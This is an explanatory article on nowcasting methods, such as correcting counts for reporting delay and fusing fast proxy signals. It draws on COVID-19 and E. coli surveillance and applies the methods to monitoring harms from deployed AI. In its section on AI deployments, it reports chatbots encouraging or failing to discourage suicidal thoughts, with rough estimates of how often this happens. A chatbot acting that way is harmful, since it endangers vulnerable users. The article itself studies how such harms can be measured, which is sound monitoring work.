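# Nowcasting Epidemics and Monitoring AI Deployments: Estimating a Hidden State from Fast Proxies and Late Outcome Counts

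## What a nowcast estimates, in an epidemic and in an AI deployment

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of a quantity from data that are still incomplete or indirect. Economists nowcast gross domestic product and inflation, whose official figures come out late. Actuaries first developed the methods for delayed counts to allow for insurance claims they had not yet received, and epidemiologists later applied these methods to HIV, influenza and COVID-19 (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*). People who monitor deployed AI systems have a broadly similar problem. They want to know how much harm is occurring this week, but the confirmed cases will reach them months from now, if at all.

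### Germany on 18 November 2021

On 18 November 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of Germany's sixteen states agreed to tie restrictions on public life to one number, each state's reported hospitalisation rate, which counts COVID-19 patients per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. The German Federal Government's *Video conference between the Federal Chancellor and the Heads of Government* (2021) sets out the rules they agreed. In a state above 3, only vaccinated or recovered people could enter places such as restaurants and sporting events. Above 6, they would also need a negative test, mainly in places such as clubs and bars. A state could lift the rules after five days below the threshold.

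Officials in Baden-Württemberg, in the south-west, saw a reported rate of 5.7 that afternoon, just under the second threshold. The Landesgesundheitsamt Baden-Württemberg's *Lagebericht COVID-19* (2021), the state health office's daily bulletin, also listed 414 new cases per 100,000 in seven days and 439 COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The national rate was 5.3, according to Klinikum Karlsruhe's *Lagebericht aus dem Klinikum am 19.11.2021* (2021), a hospital briefing that relayed the figure from the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health institute.

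These figures were far too low. Wolffram and colleagues found that the same-day value included only 50 to 60% of the hospitalisations that the RKI would eventually count for that day, rising to about 85% after two weeks. At that rate, Baden-Württemberg's 5.7 would have ended up between 9.5 and 11.4. This is a rough calculation, since the percentages are national and come from the five months that followed. Officials nonetheless applied the thresholds to the first, uncorrected figure. The shortfall also varied between states. Same-day values exceeded 75% of the final count in Bremen and stayed below 50% in Saxony, so a reported 6 meant a final value under 8 in Bremen and over 12 in Saxony. A uniform shortfall would have done little damage, because a threshold of 6 on early data would then have amounted to the same higher threshold on final data in every state.

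Part of the shortfall comes from how the RKI defined the rate. It counted each hospitalisation under the day a local health authority registered the patient's positive test, although the German Federal Government's *Merkel* (2021), a public summary of the meeting, describes the rate as the number of patients admitted within seven days. For example, a woman whose test was registered on 15 November might enter hospital on the 22nd, and the RKI might receive the report of her admission on the 25th. The count for the 15th would not include her on 18 November, when she was still at home, but would include her by the 25th. The figures available to the officials who met on the 18th therefore left out some patients whose admissions had not yet been reported and others who had not yet gone to hospital.

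### Hidden states, dates and proxies

Those officials wanted to know a *hidden state*, a current quantity that cannot be observed directly. Each later record relevant to it has an *event date*, the day something happened, and a *report date*, the day the record entered the data. The time between the two dates is the *reporting delay*.

The report date is easy to get wrong. Swiss hospital records, for example, carried the date of symptom onset, the date of hospitalisation and the date the report reached the Federal Office of Public Health. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) uses the date the report arrived, because no analyst could have seen the case earlier. An analyst who used the date of hospitalisation instead would miss part of the delay and still estimate too low.

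Because of the delay, a chart of cases by event date nearly always dips at the right-hand edge. NFIDD's *Introduction to nowcasting*, a course for epidemiologists, attributes this artificial dip to *right truncation*, which means that recent data are missing events that have happened but have not yet been reported. It defines the aim of nowcasting as predicting what the series will look like once all the delayed reports are in.

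While waiting for those reports, an analyst can use a *fast proxy*, a signal available within hours or days that moves with the hidden state but does not measure it, such as the volume of internet searches for "loss of smell". An *outcome count* is a slower count of confirmed events, such as hospital admissions or verified AI incidents. To compare these counts over time, the analyst also needs the *exposure*, the amount of use or contact in which harm could occur. For cars this is miles driven, and for a chatbot it may be the number of conversations.

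A little notation separates a nowcast from its neighbours. Let $x_s$ be the hidden state on day $s$, and let $D_t$ be the *as-of data* for day $t$, meaning the data exactly as they stood on that day, before later revisions. Then

- a nowcast estimates $x_t$ from $D_t$;
- a backcast estimates $x_{t-k}$ from $D_t$, for some day $k$ days in the past;
- a forecast estimates $x_{t+h}$ from $D_t$, for some day $h$ days ahead.

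Epidemiologists are relaxed about the line between backcasting and nowcasting. In *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) estimated infections in American counties for each of the previous ten days and called this nowcasting, while noting that it is technically backcasting. The line between a nowcast and a forecast matters more, since a forecast also depends on what people and viruses do next. Yet a nowcast of the German rate was partly a forecast, because completing the figure for 18 November meant predicting admissions that had not yet happened. According to *Nowcasts*, a training document from the CDC, the American public health agency, nowcasts are most accurate where reporting delays are stable and predictable, which is often not the case early in an outbreak.

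### Targets that arrive late and targets that never arrive

Anyone who nowcasts the German hospitalisation rate can eventually check their estimates against nearly complete data. Wolffram and colleagues collected daily estimates from eight teams and scored them against the data as they stood on 8 August 2022, 100 days after the study ended. That cutoff was partly a convention, since corrections of more than 3% were still to come 70 days after the date being estimated, but the data were complete enough to measure the teams' errors.

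Many infected people never take a test and are never recorded, so the total number of infections can't be counted directly, even in retrospect. Statisticians call such a quantity latent. Jahja and colleagues estimated only the symptomatic infections that would eventually appear in case reports, arguing that any adjustment for the rest relies on assumptions that are "difficult to substantiate". Even this smaller number couldn't be fully observed, because the public case counts were organized by report date instead of the day symptoms began, so they had to judge their real-time estimates against later estimates from fuller data.

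People often confuse these two targets. Suppose 1,000 people catch a virus on Monday, 400 of them will eventually test positive, and 100 of those results are in by Friday. An analyst can get from 100 to 400 by correcting for reporting delays, but she can't get from 400 to 1,000 without knowing what share of infections the tests ever detect. If infections then double to 2,000 while that share halves from 40% to 20%, her delay-corrected count stays at 400 and she sees a flat epidemic. This is *ascertainment bias*, the distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the data.

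Both sorts of target exist for AI. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*), so a nowcast of this week's reported collisions can be checked within a month. Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves are mostly latent, since hardly anyone reports them. Unlike with untested infections, though, the company that runs the chatbot may well hold a record, in the form of a transcript that someone would have to find and read.

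### Signals from fast to slow

In an epidemic, different signals appear at different stages of an illness. A person loses their sense of smell and searches for the symptom, perhaps answers a survey, takes a test, and in a bad case enters hospital. Jahja and colleagues chose their searches, surveys and medical claims because each reflects a moment between infection and the official case report. They put the typical lag from first symptoms to that report at 5 to 10 days, with some cases taking 30 days or more. The lags given below for wastewater and deaths are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

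| Epidemic signal | Typical lag | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | About a day | News coverage sends healthy people searching |
| Symptom surveys | About a day | Some groups answer more than others; other illnesses share the symptoms |
| Wastewater | Several days | Rainfall, and differences in how much virus people shed |
| Tests | 5–10 days after symptoms begin | Access to tests and willingness to take one |
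| Admissions | One to several weeks | Severe cases only, and severity changes with the variant |
| Deaths | Several weeks or more | A small share of infections, mostly among the old and frail |

The slow signals are more reliable than the fast ones, though their link to infections can also shift. When the milder Omicron variant displaced Delta in January 2022, a smaller share of German cases led to hospital admission. The one team in Wolffram and colleagues' study that had assumed a constant share produced estimates that were too high.

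A similar table for AI looks tidy enough, but the lags in it are much looser.

| AI signal | Typical lag | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Minutes to hours | A measure of exposure, with no information on harm |
| Automated flags | Minutes to days | Missed cases and false alarms |
| User complaints | Hours to weeks | Only users who notice a harm and bother to write |
| Press reports | A day to many months | A preference for dramatic and novel cases |
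| Mandatory reports | Days to weeks, by legal deadline | Narrow definitions of what companies must report |
| Lawsuits | Months to years | Only harms with a willing plaintiff and an identifiable defendant |

For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its press reports, though a few very late articles can raise that mean. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. A mandatory collision report in California may well appear before any press coverage, while a faked video of a politician can be in the news the next day. AI harms don't follow a natural course as illnesses do. The complaint, the article or the lawsuit may come first, and many harms lead to none of them.

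Mandatory reports look like the best candidate for the role that hospital admissions play in an epidemic. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated authority. But the laws that require it are narrow. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe California's law on frontier models, which applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. It imposes no duty to publish. By their count, most of the world's AI deployments were outside any reporting scheme as of May 2026.

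### What "the state of an AI deployment" could mean

The comparison with disease surveillance comes from people who work on AI incidents. In May 2026, Sean McGregor spoke at a workshop on AI incident management held by NIST, the American standards agency. He directs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms compiled mostly from news. His slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), include the line "Nowcasting is possible! But also super hard..."

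McGregor's account of the work by Abraham and colleagues ends with this verdict, and their results support its second half. They corrected incident counts for delay, exposure and media attention, but judged that the statistical output was not enough on its own to determine risk. They proposed that panels of experts interpret it.

McGregor also urged the audience to be specific about types of incident, which matters more for AI than for a virus. An epidemiologist who asks about new infections in Bavaria today has already specified an event, a population and a period. "The state of an AI deployment" specifies none of these, and no one can estimate it without them. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event being counted, and T is the timeframe.

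The hidden state could be the rate of a named harm per conversation, $h$, or the total number of harms, $H = h \times E$, where $E$ is exposure. Mengesha and colleagues show in their main case study that the two can move in opposite directions. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

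| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support ($E$) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response ($H$) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation ($h$) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

A regulator who cares about the number of people in danger would be right to call 2025 the worse year, and an engineer who wants to know whether the safeguards improved would be right to call it the better one.

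These numbers are less certain than they look, because Mengesha and colleagues did not count the conversations. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and scaled this up to all chatbots in the United States. They took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's published results for successive models on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, both totals are too high. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from the change in those published results, weighted by use, and not from independent observation of what happened to users.

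OpenAI's results are closer to describing a third candidate, the model's tendency to misbehave, which is the probability that it responds badly in a given situation. This is a property of the model, as infectiousness is a property of a virus. A model that would explain how to make a poison has this tendency even if no one has asked it to and no such harm has occurred. The tendency can also change for every user at once. In the estimates that Mengesha and colleagues used, the share of undesired responses from ChatGPT's default model dropped from about 60% in July 2025 to about 20% in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Testers can measure a tendency directly in whatever situations they think to construct, but converting it into a rate or a total also requires knowing how often real users create those situations.

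## Correcting recent counts for reporting delay

Reporting delay is the easiest distortion to correct, because we can estimate from past delays how much of a recent count is still missing. If 60% of hospital reports usually arrive within a week, 60 reports after one week suggest an eventual total of about 100. Insurers need the same kind of estimate for claims "incurred but not reported" to decide how much money to hold in reserve (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025, *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*).

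### The reporting triangle

Suppose that exactly 100 events happen every week. Of the reports, 30% arrive in the same week, 40% a week later, 20% two weeks later and 10% three weeks later. At the end of week 4, an analyst has these data:

| Event week | Same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
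| 1 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 20 | – | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | – | – | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| 4 | 30 | – | – | – | 30 | 30% | 100 |

The dashes mark reports that have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists call this layout, with event dates down the side and delays across the top, a *reporting triangle*, after the shape of the filled cells. The number of events stayed constant, and the raw counts fall from 100 to 90, 70 and 30 only because of right truncation.

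To remove it, the analyst divides each count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. Let $N(t,T)$ be the number of events from week $t$ that are in the data by week $T$, and let $F(d)$ be the share of reports that arrive within $d$ weeks. The estimate of the final count is

$$\hat N(t) = \frac{N(t,T)}{F(T-t)}$$

For week 4 this gives 30 / 0.30 = 100. The same calculation raised Baden-Württemberg's reported rate of 5.7 to between 9.5 and 11.4.

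The number of events reported in the same week varies by chance, and dividing by a small expected share magnifies that variation. If each of the 100 events has an independent 30% chance of being reported in the same week, the first count will typically differ from 30 by four or five, and the corrected count will differ from 100 by about 15. If the chance is only 5%, the corrected count's typical error grows to about 44. When the first count is zero, the corrected count is also zero, even if events occurred.

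The formula also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose that in week 5 the hospitals install faster software, and half of all reports now arrive in the same week. There are still 100 events a week, but an analyst who uses the old share computes 50 / 0.30 = 167, a false surge. If the other reports arrive as 30, 15 and 5 over the next three weeks, her estimate for week 5 drops to 114, then 106, and finally 100. But weeks 6, 7 and 8 each start at 167 too, so her chart will always show a surge in the latest week until she updates the shares. If reporting slows instead, and only 15% of reports arrive in the same week, she estimates 50 events and sees a false decline.

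### Learning the delays from recent data

Estimating the delays by simply pooling recent data gives biased results, because those data are truncated as well. The triangle above contains 290 reports, of which 120 arrived in the same week, 120 after one week, 40 after two and 10 after three. Pooling them gives shares of 41, 41, 14 and 3%, instead of the true 30, 40, 20 and 10%. Short delays are over-represented because all four weeks include same-week reports, but only week 1 is old enough to include reports that arrived three weeks late. With the pooled shares, the corrected counts are 100, 93, 85 and 73, which still show a false decline, though a smaller one.

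The remedy is to start from the longest delay and work down, at each step using only the weeks that are old enough to show it:

- In week 1, 10 of the 100 reports took three weeks, so 90% arrive within two.
- In weeks 1 and 2, 40 of the 180 reports that arrived within two weeks took the full two. That is 22%, so the share arriving within one week is 78% of 90%, or 70%.
- In weeks 1 to 3, 120 of the 210 reports that arrived within one week took the full week. That is 57%, so the share arriving in the same week is 43% of 70%, or 30%.

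This recovers the true shares exactly. Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, give the general form, which they take from earlier work by the statistician Lawless. The proportion computed at each step is the reverse-time hazard, $g(d) = P(\text{delay} = d \mid \text{delay} \le d)$, and

$$F(d) = \prod_{i=d+1}^{D} \bigl(1 - g(i)\bigr)$$

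where $D$ is the longest delay the analyst allows for.

Jahja and colleagues arrived at much the same procedure for COVID-19 in the United States. They needed to estimate the delay from first symptoms to case report so that they could work back from reports to infections. They called the procedure Kaplan–Meier-like, after the standard method for estimating survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The adjustment brought their real-time delay estimates much closer to those they later obtained from the full records, at every lag they tested from two to ten days.

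These adjustments cannot fix missing or wrong dates. In the federal case records that Jahja and colleagues used, more than half the rows had no date of first symptoms. When the report date was missing, someone had sometimes filled in the symptom date, which made the delay look like zero. Nearly all of California's complete records showed a zero delay, and none of Delaware's did. Jahja and colleagues discarded every record with a zero delay, which also removed any true same-day reports.

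### When two errors cancel

In the summer of 2011, contaminated sprouts caused one of the largest outbreaks of toxin-producing *E. coli* ever recorded. In Germany, 855 people developed haemolytic-uraemic syndrome (HUS), a severe complication that can destroy the kidneys. The Robert Koch Institute wanted a daily count of HUS patients entering hospital, but each report went from the hospital to the local health department, then to the state, then to the institute, with a median delay of five to six days. On 23 May the authorities asked health departments to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and the delays fell sharply.

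Höhle and an der Heiden later replayed the outbreak day by day, using only the reports that had arrived by each date. They made 330 nowcasts with each method, for days 3 to 12 days in the past. They left out the latest three days because they considered those estimates too dominated by chance. Their main score penalises both a wrong central estimate and misplaced confidence, and lower is better.

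| Method | Mean score | True value outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learns delays without adjusting for truncation | 1.79 | 7% |
| Adjusts for truncation | 1.77 | 5% |
| Also allows for the change on 23 May and smooths the epidemic curve | 1.39 | 9% |
| Simple division, with a bell-curve margin of error | 15.23 | 16% |

Simple division did badly mainly because of its margins of error. Its central estimates were typically off by 2.5 patients, the same as those of the more elaborate method that adjusts for truncation. But its margins of error assumed a bell curve, which describes the uncertainty poorly when there are only a few patients a day. On days with no reports yet, it estimated zero patients with no margin of error.

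The first two rows are surprisingly close, and for the most recent days the method that ignored truncation did better. When Höhle and an der Heiden simulated the same outbreak with constant delays, the truncation-adjusted method did better at every lag. In the real outbreak, two errors happened to cancel out. Ignoring truncation makes delays look too short, and after 23 May the delays really had become shorter. If hospitals had been overwhelmed and delays had grown, the two errors would have added together, and the nowcast would have been much too low.

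The best method had the date of the change built in. But early in the outbreak, when officials most needed a reliable number, it was no better than the others and tended to extrapolate the rising curve too far.

### How well the correction works

The best evidence comes from the German hospitalisation rate, because Wolffram and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance and collected the nowcasts in real time. From 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, eight teams estimated the final rate every day, for that day and the 28 days before it. Six were academic groups, and the other two were the Robert Koch Institute and the data team of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Most teams cut the error by roughly 80% compared with the uncorrected figures, and the best individual model cut it by about 90%. That model also used the number of confirmed infections and allowed for delays of up to 84 days.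 For the most recent days, which matter most to officials, a plain average of all the teams' estimates was more accurate than any single team's.

Most teams were too confident. They had set the maximum delay at around 40 days and so left out reports that arrived later, which made their estimates for two weeks earlier slightly too low, often by more than their own margins of error. The two models with the most realistic margins based them on the errors in their own past nowcasts. One of these, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, was little more than the division described above. Its central estimates were mediocre, but its realistic margins narrowly gave it the best overall score at the level of the German states. It improved further when the team later reran it with a maximum delay of 80 days.

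The larger failures all came from sudden changes in reporting. In November 2021, hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed and reports slowed down, so the nowcasts were too low. The models could not flag this disruption, but the organisers knew about it and put a warning on their website. In January 2022, Bremen deleted a batch of hospitalisations, presumably entered by mistake, and the nowcasts made just before the deletion turned out too high. After the Easter weekend, when fewer reports than usual had come in, the national nowcast was considerably too low.

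Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, turned the Karlsruhe method into a general software package and added an adjustment for counts of zero. While checking their version against the original, they found a bug in the original's margins of error. Their corrected version reduced the error by 12% at the national level, so the simple method was even more competitive than the contest had suggested.

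They then varied the method to see what mattered. Numbers below 1 mean a smaller error than the default.

| Data | Variation | Error relative to default |
|---|---|---|
| German COVID-19, by age group | Separate delays for each weekday | 0.93 |
| | Twice as much past data | 0.94 |
| | Half as much past data | 1.08 |
| | National delays applied to every age group | 1.14 |
| English norovirus, winter 2023/24 | Separate delays for each weekday, short history | 1.51 |
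| | Separate delays for each weekday, long history | 1.26 |
| | Last week's counts repeated, with no delay correction | 2.29 |
| | A more complex statistical model | 0.65 |

Estimating reporting delays separately for each weekday improved nowcasts for COVID-19 but worsened them for norovirus. Johnson and colleagues think this is because splitting the norovirus data by weekday forced them to use older data, from when delays were different. Using one group's delays for another can also increase error. Reports on children under five arrived after 3.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for adults aged 35 to 59. When Johnson and colleagues applied the national delays to the young children, the error more than doubled.

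Their evaluation on the German data counted only reports that arrived within 40 days, which excluded the very late reports that most of the original teams had failed to anticipate. The 95% margins contained 96% of final values, but this was a somewhat easier test than the original teams faced.

### The Omicron estimate of December 2021

On 20 December 2021 the CDC announced that the new Omicron variant had caused 73% of the previous week's COVID-19 infections in the United States, nearly six times its share a week earlier (Stobbe, 2021, *Omicron now accounts for 73% of US COVID cases*). Eight days later the agency cut the figure for the same week to 22.5% (UPI, 2021), which meant that Delta had still been dominant.

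A laboratory has to sequence the virus to identify a variant, and the median time from taking a sample to having the sequence was 15 days. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues, 2022), the CDC's own account, reports that the agency handled this delay by fitting a regression to 21 weeks of sequences and extending each variant's growth into the latest two weeks. This method is closer to a forecast than dividing counts by the share of reports received, and any error in the growth rate compounds over those two weeks.

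The CDC blamed the speed of the variant's growth. A spokesperson told Fox News that the original chart had included "a wide predictive interval", and the agency's statement to a television station, quoted by 13News Now, added that "this speed introduces variability into the model". The growth rate does explain much of the size of the revision. Lambrou and colleagues later put Omicron's early doubling time at 3.2 days. If the ratio of Omicron to other variants doubles at that pace, Omicron's share takes about ten days to rise from 22.5% to 73%, so the estimate was wrong by 51 percentage points but only about ten days early. With Delta's doubling time of 7.2 days, being ten days early would have moved the estimate from 22.5% to only about 43%.

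The Week's *CDC makes 'significant' slash to estimate of Omicron's prevalence nationwide* relayed criticism from outside experts that the agency had communicated its uncertainty poorly. This criticism is compatible with the CDC's defence, since the chart showed the interval but the headlines gave 73%.

Lambrou and colleagues also note that laboratories may sequence some samples sooner than others, a possible bias that matters in many other settings too. Certain PCR tests gave an unusual result for Omicron, and laboratories sometimes gave priority to samples with that result. Suppose Omicron's true share is 20%, and that 60% of Omicron sequences but only 30% of the others arrive within a week. After a week, Omicron will make up a third of the sequences received. Correcting all the counts for the same average delay leaves that share unchanged. An analyst would need to estimate a separate delay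 for each variant, which is hard for one that appeared only two weeks ago. The CDC adjusted for known over-sampling of such specimens, and it did not attribute the December revision to this bias.

### Delays in AI incident data

New kinds of AI harm may well pose the same problem, since journalists are more likely to report the first case of its kind quickly than the fiftieth. Abraham and colleagues estimated delays separately for autonomous vehicles and deepfakes and got very different results.

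For autonomous vehicles, the 170-day mean delay hides a very uneven distribution. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. If the unit is days, then

- the median delay is $e^{2.84}$, or about 17 days;
- about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days;
- about 12% take more than a year.

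At the end of a month, some of its incidents are 30 days old and others happened yesterday, so an analyst should expect only about 44% of them to have been reported. Dividing by 0.44 turns one reported incident into an estimate of 2.3, and two into 4.5. Abraham and colleagues had 75 incidents over 128 months, or about 0.6 a month. A single news article therefore moves the estimate by almost four times the average monthly count, and in the many months without any reports the estimate stays at zero. The correction works for the German rate, which rested on thousands of patients a week, but it gives mostly noise with counts this small.

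The delay estimates are also uncertain. Before fitting the curve, Abraham and colleagues dropped records with negative delays or delays of more than five years, typically 8 to 13% of the total. A negative delay is clearly a wrong date, but a very long one may be real, and dropping real delays makes reporting look faster than it is. They corrected only the latest six months because 95% of observed delays were shorter than their chosen window, but the fitted curve implies that about 18% of incidents would still be unreported after six months. A nowcast of incidents also requires the delay to the first report, and the 75 incidents had 565 press reports between them. If the fitted delays include follow-up articles about known incidents, they are too long.

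The median reporting delay for deepfakes since 2021 is one day. Taken at face value, this would mean that the data are almost complete after a week and need no meaningful correction. The delay may be short because many deepfakes are public by nature and so are reported almost as soon as they appear, but several other things could produce the same figure.

Slow reports may not have arrived yet. The deepfake data end in September 2025, so an incident from that June could have a recorded delay of three months at most. Incidents surged from 2023 onwards, so many are recent, which biases naive estimates towards short delays. Truncation alone is unlikely to bring the median down to one day, though, unless a very large number of reports were still outstanding. Another possible reason is how dates are entered. If nobody knows when a fake first circulated, an editor may enter the date of the first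 article, which would create a short delay, as the filled-in dates did in the American COVID-19 records.

The most worrying possibility is that slow cases are never reported. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deepfake frauds make the news the next day, and the other 900 never do because the victims are embarrassed or never realise they were deceived. The median delay among reported cases is one day. An analyst would rightly conclude that all the reports are in, and her corrected count would be 100.

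She could rule out part of this with as-of data. To check whether reporting was really fast, she could take a copy of the database from the end of 2023 and count how many incidents from that year editors added in 2024 and 2025. Many late additions would show that the one-day median was misleading, but she would learn nothing about the 900 if there were none.

### Late reports and missing reports

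Let $N$ be the true number of events in a week, $\pi$ the share that are ever reported, and $F(d)$ the fraction of those reports that arrive within $d$ weeks. After $d$ weeks the analyst has about $\pi N F(d)$ reports, and dividing by $F(d)$ gives $\pi N$, not $N$. Estimating the delays more accurately does not help estimate $\pi$, because the delay data include only reported events.

The boundary between late and missing reports also depends on the maximum delay the analyst chooses. An analyst who sets it at 40 days treats a report on day 41 as if it would never come, which is why most of the German teams' estimates were slightly too low. The undercount is a few percent for hospital admissions, but it could be much larger for AI harms, since some may first surface in a lawsuit years later.

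California's mandatory collision reports allow a partial check. Abraham and colleagues shifted the press-based counts by up to six months in either direction and found no significant correlation with the mandatory counts at any shift. Lateness is therefore probably not the main reason the two disagree. To estimate $\pi$, an analyst needs a source that does not depend on someone deciding to report.

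## Combining fast proxies with slow counts

Delay correction is least reliable for the last few days, when hardly any reports have arrived. Searches and surveys already exist for those days, and *sensor fusion* uses them to fill the gap. It turns each signal into an estimate of the same hidden state and combines the estimates, weighted by their past errors. When Jahja and colleagues estimated COVID-19 infections in American counties, they went through four steps:

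1. Work back from case reports to the infections on each past day.
2. For each proxy, fit a regression that predicts those past infections.
3. Put the latest value of each proxy into its regression, which gives several estimates of current infections.
4. Combine the estimates into one.

### From reports back to infections

The cases that authorities report on one day belong to people who fell ill on many earlier days. Let $x_s$ be the number of people who fall ill on day $s$ and will eventually appear in the case reports. Let $p(k)$ be the share of them who appear $k$ days later. The expected number of reports on day $t$ is

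$$E[y_t] = \sum_{k=1}^{d} p(k)\,x_{t-k}$$

where $d$ is the longest delay, which Jahja and colleagues set at 45 days. Mathematicians call this sum a convolution. *Deconvolution* is the reverse calculation, from the reports $y$ back to the infections $x$, using shares $p(k)$ learned from past delays.

Suppose half of all cases are reported one day after symptoms begin and the other half after two days. If 100 people fall ill on Monday, 200 on Tuesday and 400 on Wednesday, there will be 50 reports on Tuesday, 150 on Wednesday and 300 on Thursday. An analyst who sees only the reports can work out how many people fell ill each day. Tuesday's 50 reports are half of Monday's cases, so 100 people fell ill on Monday. The other 50 are reported on Wednesday, so the remaining 100 reports that day are half of Tuesday's cases, and 200 people fell ill on Tuesday. The analyst can repeat this for each later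 day.

A small error in one day's reports carries through to later estimates. If Tuesday had 60 reports instead of 50, the same steps would give 120, 180 and 420 infections. The ten extra reports cause errors of +20, −20 and +20, which keep alternating for as long as the series lasts. Jahja and colleagues therefore looked for a smooth curve that roughly reproduces the reports, with a penalty for abrupt changes of shape.

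The latest days are even harder to estimate because, on Thursday evening for example, only half of Wednesday's cases and none of Thursday's have appeared. Jahja and colleagues made the curve end in a straight line and penalised changes more heavily nearer the present. These two restrictions improved accuracy more than all the proxies did.

### From a proxy to an estimate

Jahja and colleagues used five proxies. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey that asked Facebook users about illness in their household or community, and one from Google searches for loss of smell or taste. For each proxy and each place, they fitted a straight line to roughly the last 45 days, giving recent days more weight:

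$$\hat x = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z$$

Here $z$ is the value of the proxy. If a search index stood at 20 when a county had 40 infections per 100,000 people, and at 30 when it had 60, then $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_0$ is zero. An index of 35 today gives an estimate of 70 infections per 100,000. A county whose residents search more readily gets a smaller $\beta_1$, so the method allows for local habits. It also adapts to slow changes in those habits, because the line is refitted every day.

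A sixth estimate came from an autoregression, which predicts infections only from infections on the preceding days. It serves as a simple model of how the epidemic changes over time.

### Weighting the estimates

Suppose survey data suggest 100 infections, with a standard deviation of 30 in past errors, and insurance claims suggest 140, with a standard deviation of 20. The weight on the survey that minimises the expected squared error is

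$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is 30, $\sigma_2$ is 20 and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. The claims get the remaining weight.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the survey | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 128 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 134 | 19.6 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 140 | 20.0 |

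If the errors are independent, adding the survey to the claims reduces the standard deviation from 20 to 16.6, even though the survey is the poorer signal. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 19.6, and at two-thirds the survey adds nothing. An analyst who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 will report a standard deviation of 16.6, but the actual figure will be 20.1, slightly worse than using the claims alone.

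Averaging does not reduce a bias that both signals share. If both estimates are 50 too low, any weighted average of them is also 50 too low, because the weights add up to one. Adding more signals with the same bias can make matters worse, because it narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Sixteen such estimates, with otherwise independent errors and a standard deviation of 20 each, would average to an estimate with a standard deviation of 5 that is still 50 too low.

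### Fusion as a regression

The general form of this calculation starts from the measurement equation

$$z = Hx + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the list of estimates from the various signals, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The matrix $H$ specifies what each signal measures. In the example both signals measure the same number, so $H$ is a column of two ones. When $x$ is a list of flu levels in several states, a signal that exists only for a region of three equally populous states has one-third for each of them in its row. If $R$ holds the variances and covariances of the noise, the fused estimate is

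$$\hat x = (H^{T}R^{-1}H)^{-1}H^{T}R^{-1}z$$

For two signals this reduces to the weights above.

Usually no one knows $R$ in advance. But if the true state becomes known later, as the official American flu figures do after about a week, the analyst can estimate $R$ from past errors. Jahja, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Kalman Filter, Sensor Fusion, and Constrained Regression*, proved that fusion with this estimate of $R$ gives exactly the same answer as a regression of past states on past signals. For a single state, the regression chooses weights $b$ to

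$$\text{minimise } \sum_i (x_i - b^{T}z_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } H^{T}b = 1$$

When every signal measures the same number, the constraint means that the weights add up to one. The equivalence is algebraic and holds for any data. It also shows that fusion uses the weights that would have best reproduced the recorded values of $x$.

The same work connects fusion to the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects that combines measurements with a prediction of the object's current position. Fusing that prediction with the other signals gives the same result as the filter. The autoregressive estimate in the COVID-19 study plays much the same role as this prediction.

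In practice the weights are hard to estimate. The 2019 work tested fusion on 308 flu signals for 50 states and Washington, D.C., over 140 weeks, with only about three years of weekly training data available at any time. Plain fusion was the least accurate of seven methods. It became the most accurate once Jahja and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, and dropping the constraint made it worse in every season. For COVID-19, a plain average of the available estimates generally beat four more elaborate ways of combining them, and an ordinary regression without a penalty was most often the worst. A plain average can do well because it requires no estimated weights and may lose little accuracy. In the worked example with independent errors, its standard deviation is 18.0 instead of 16.6.

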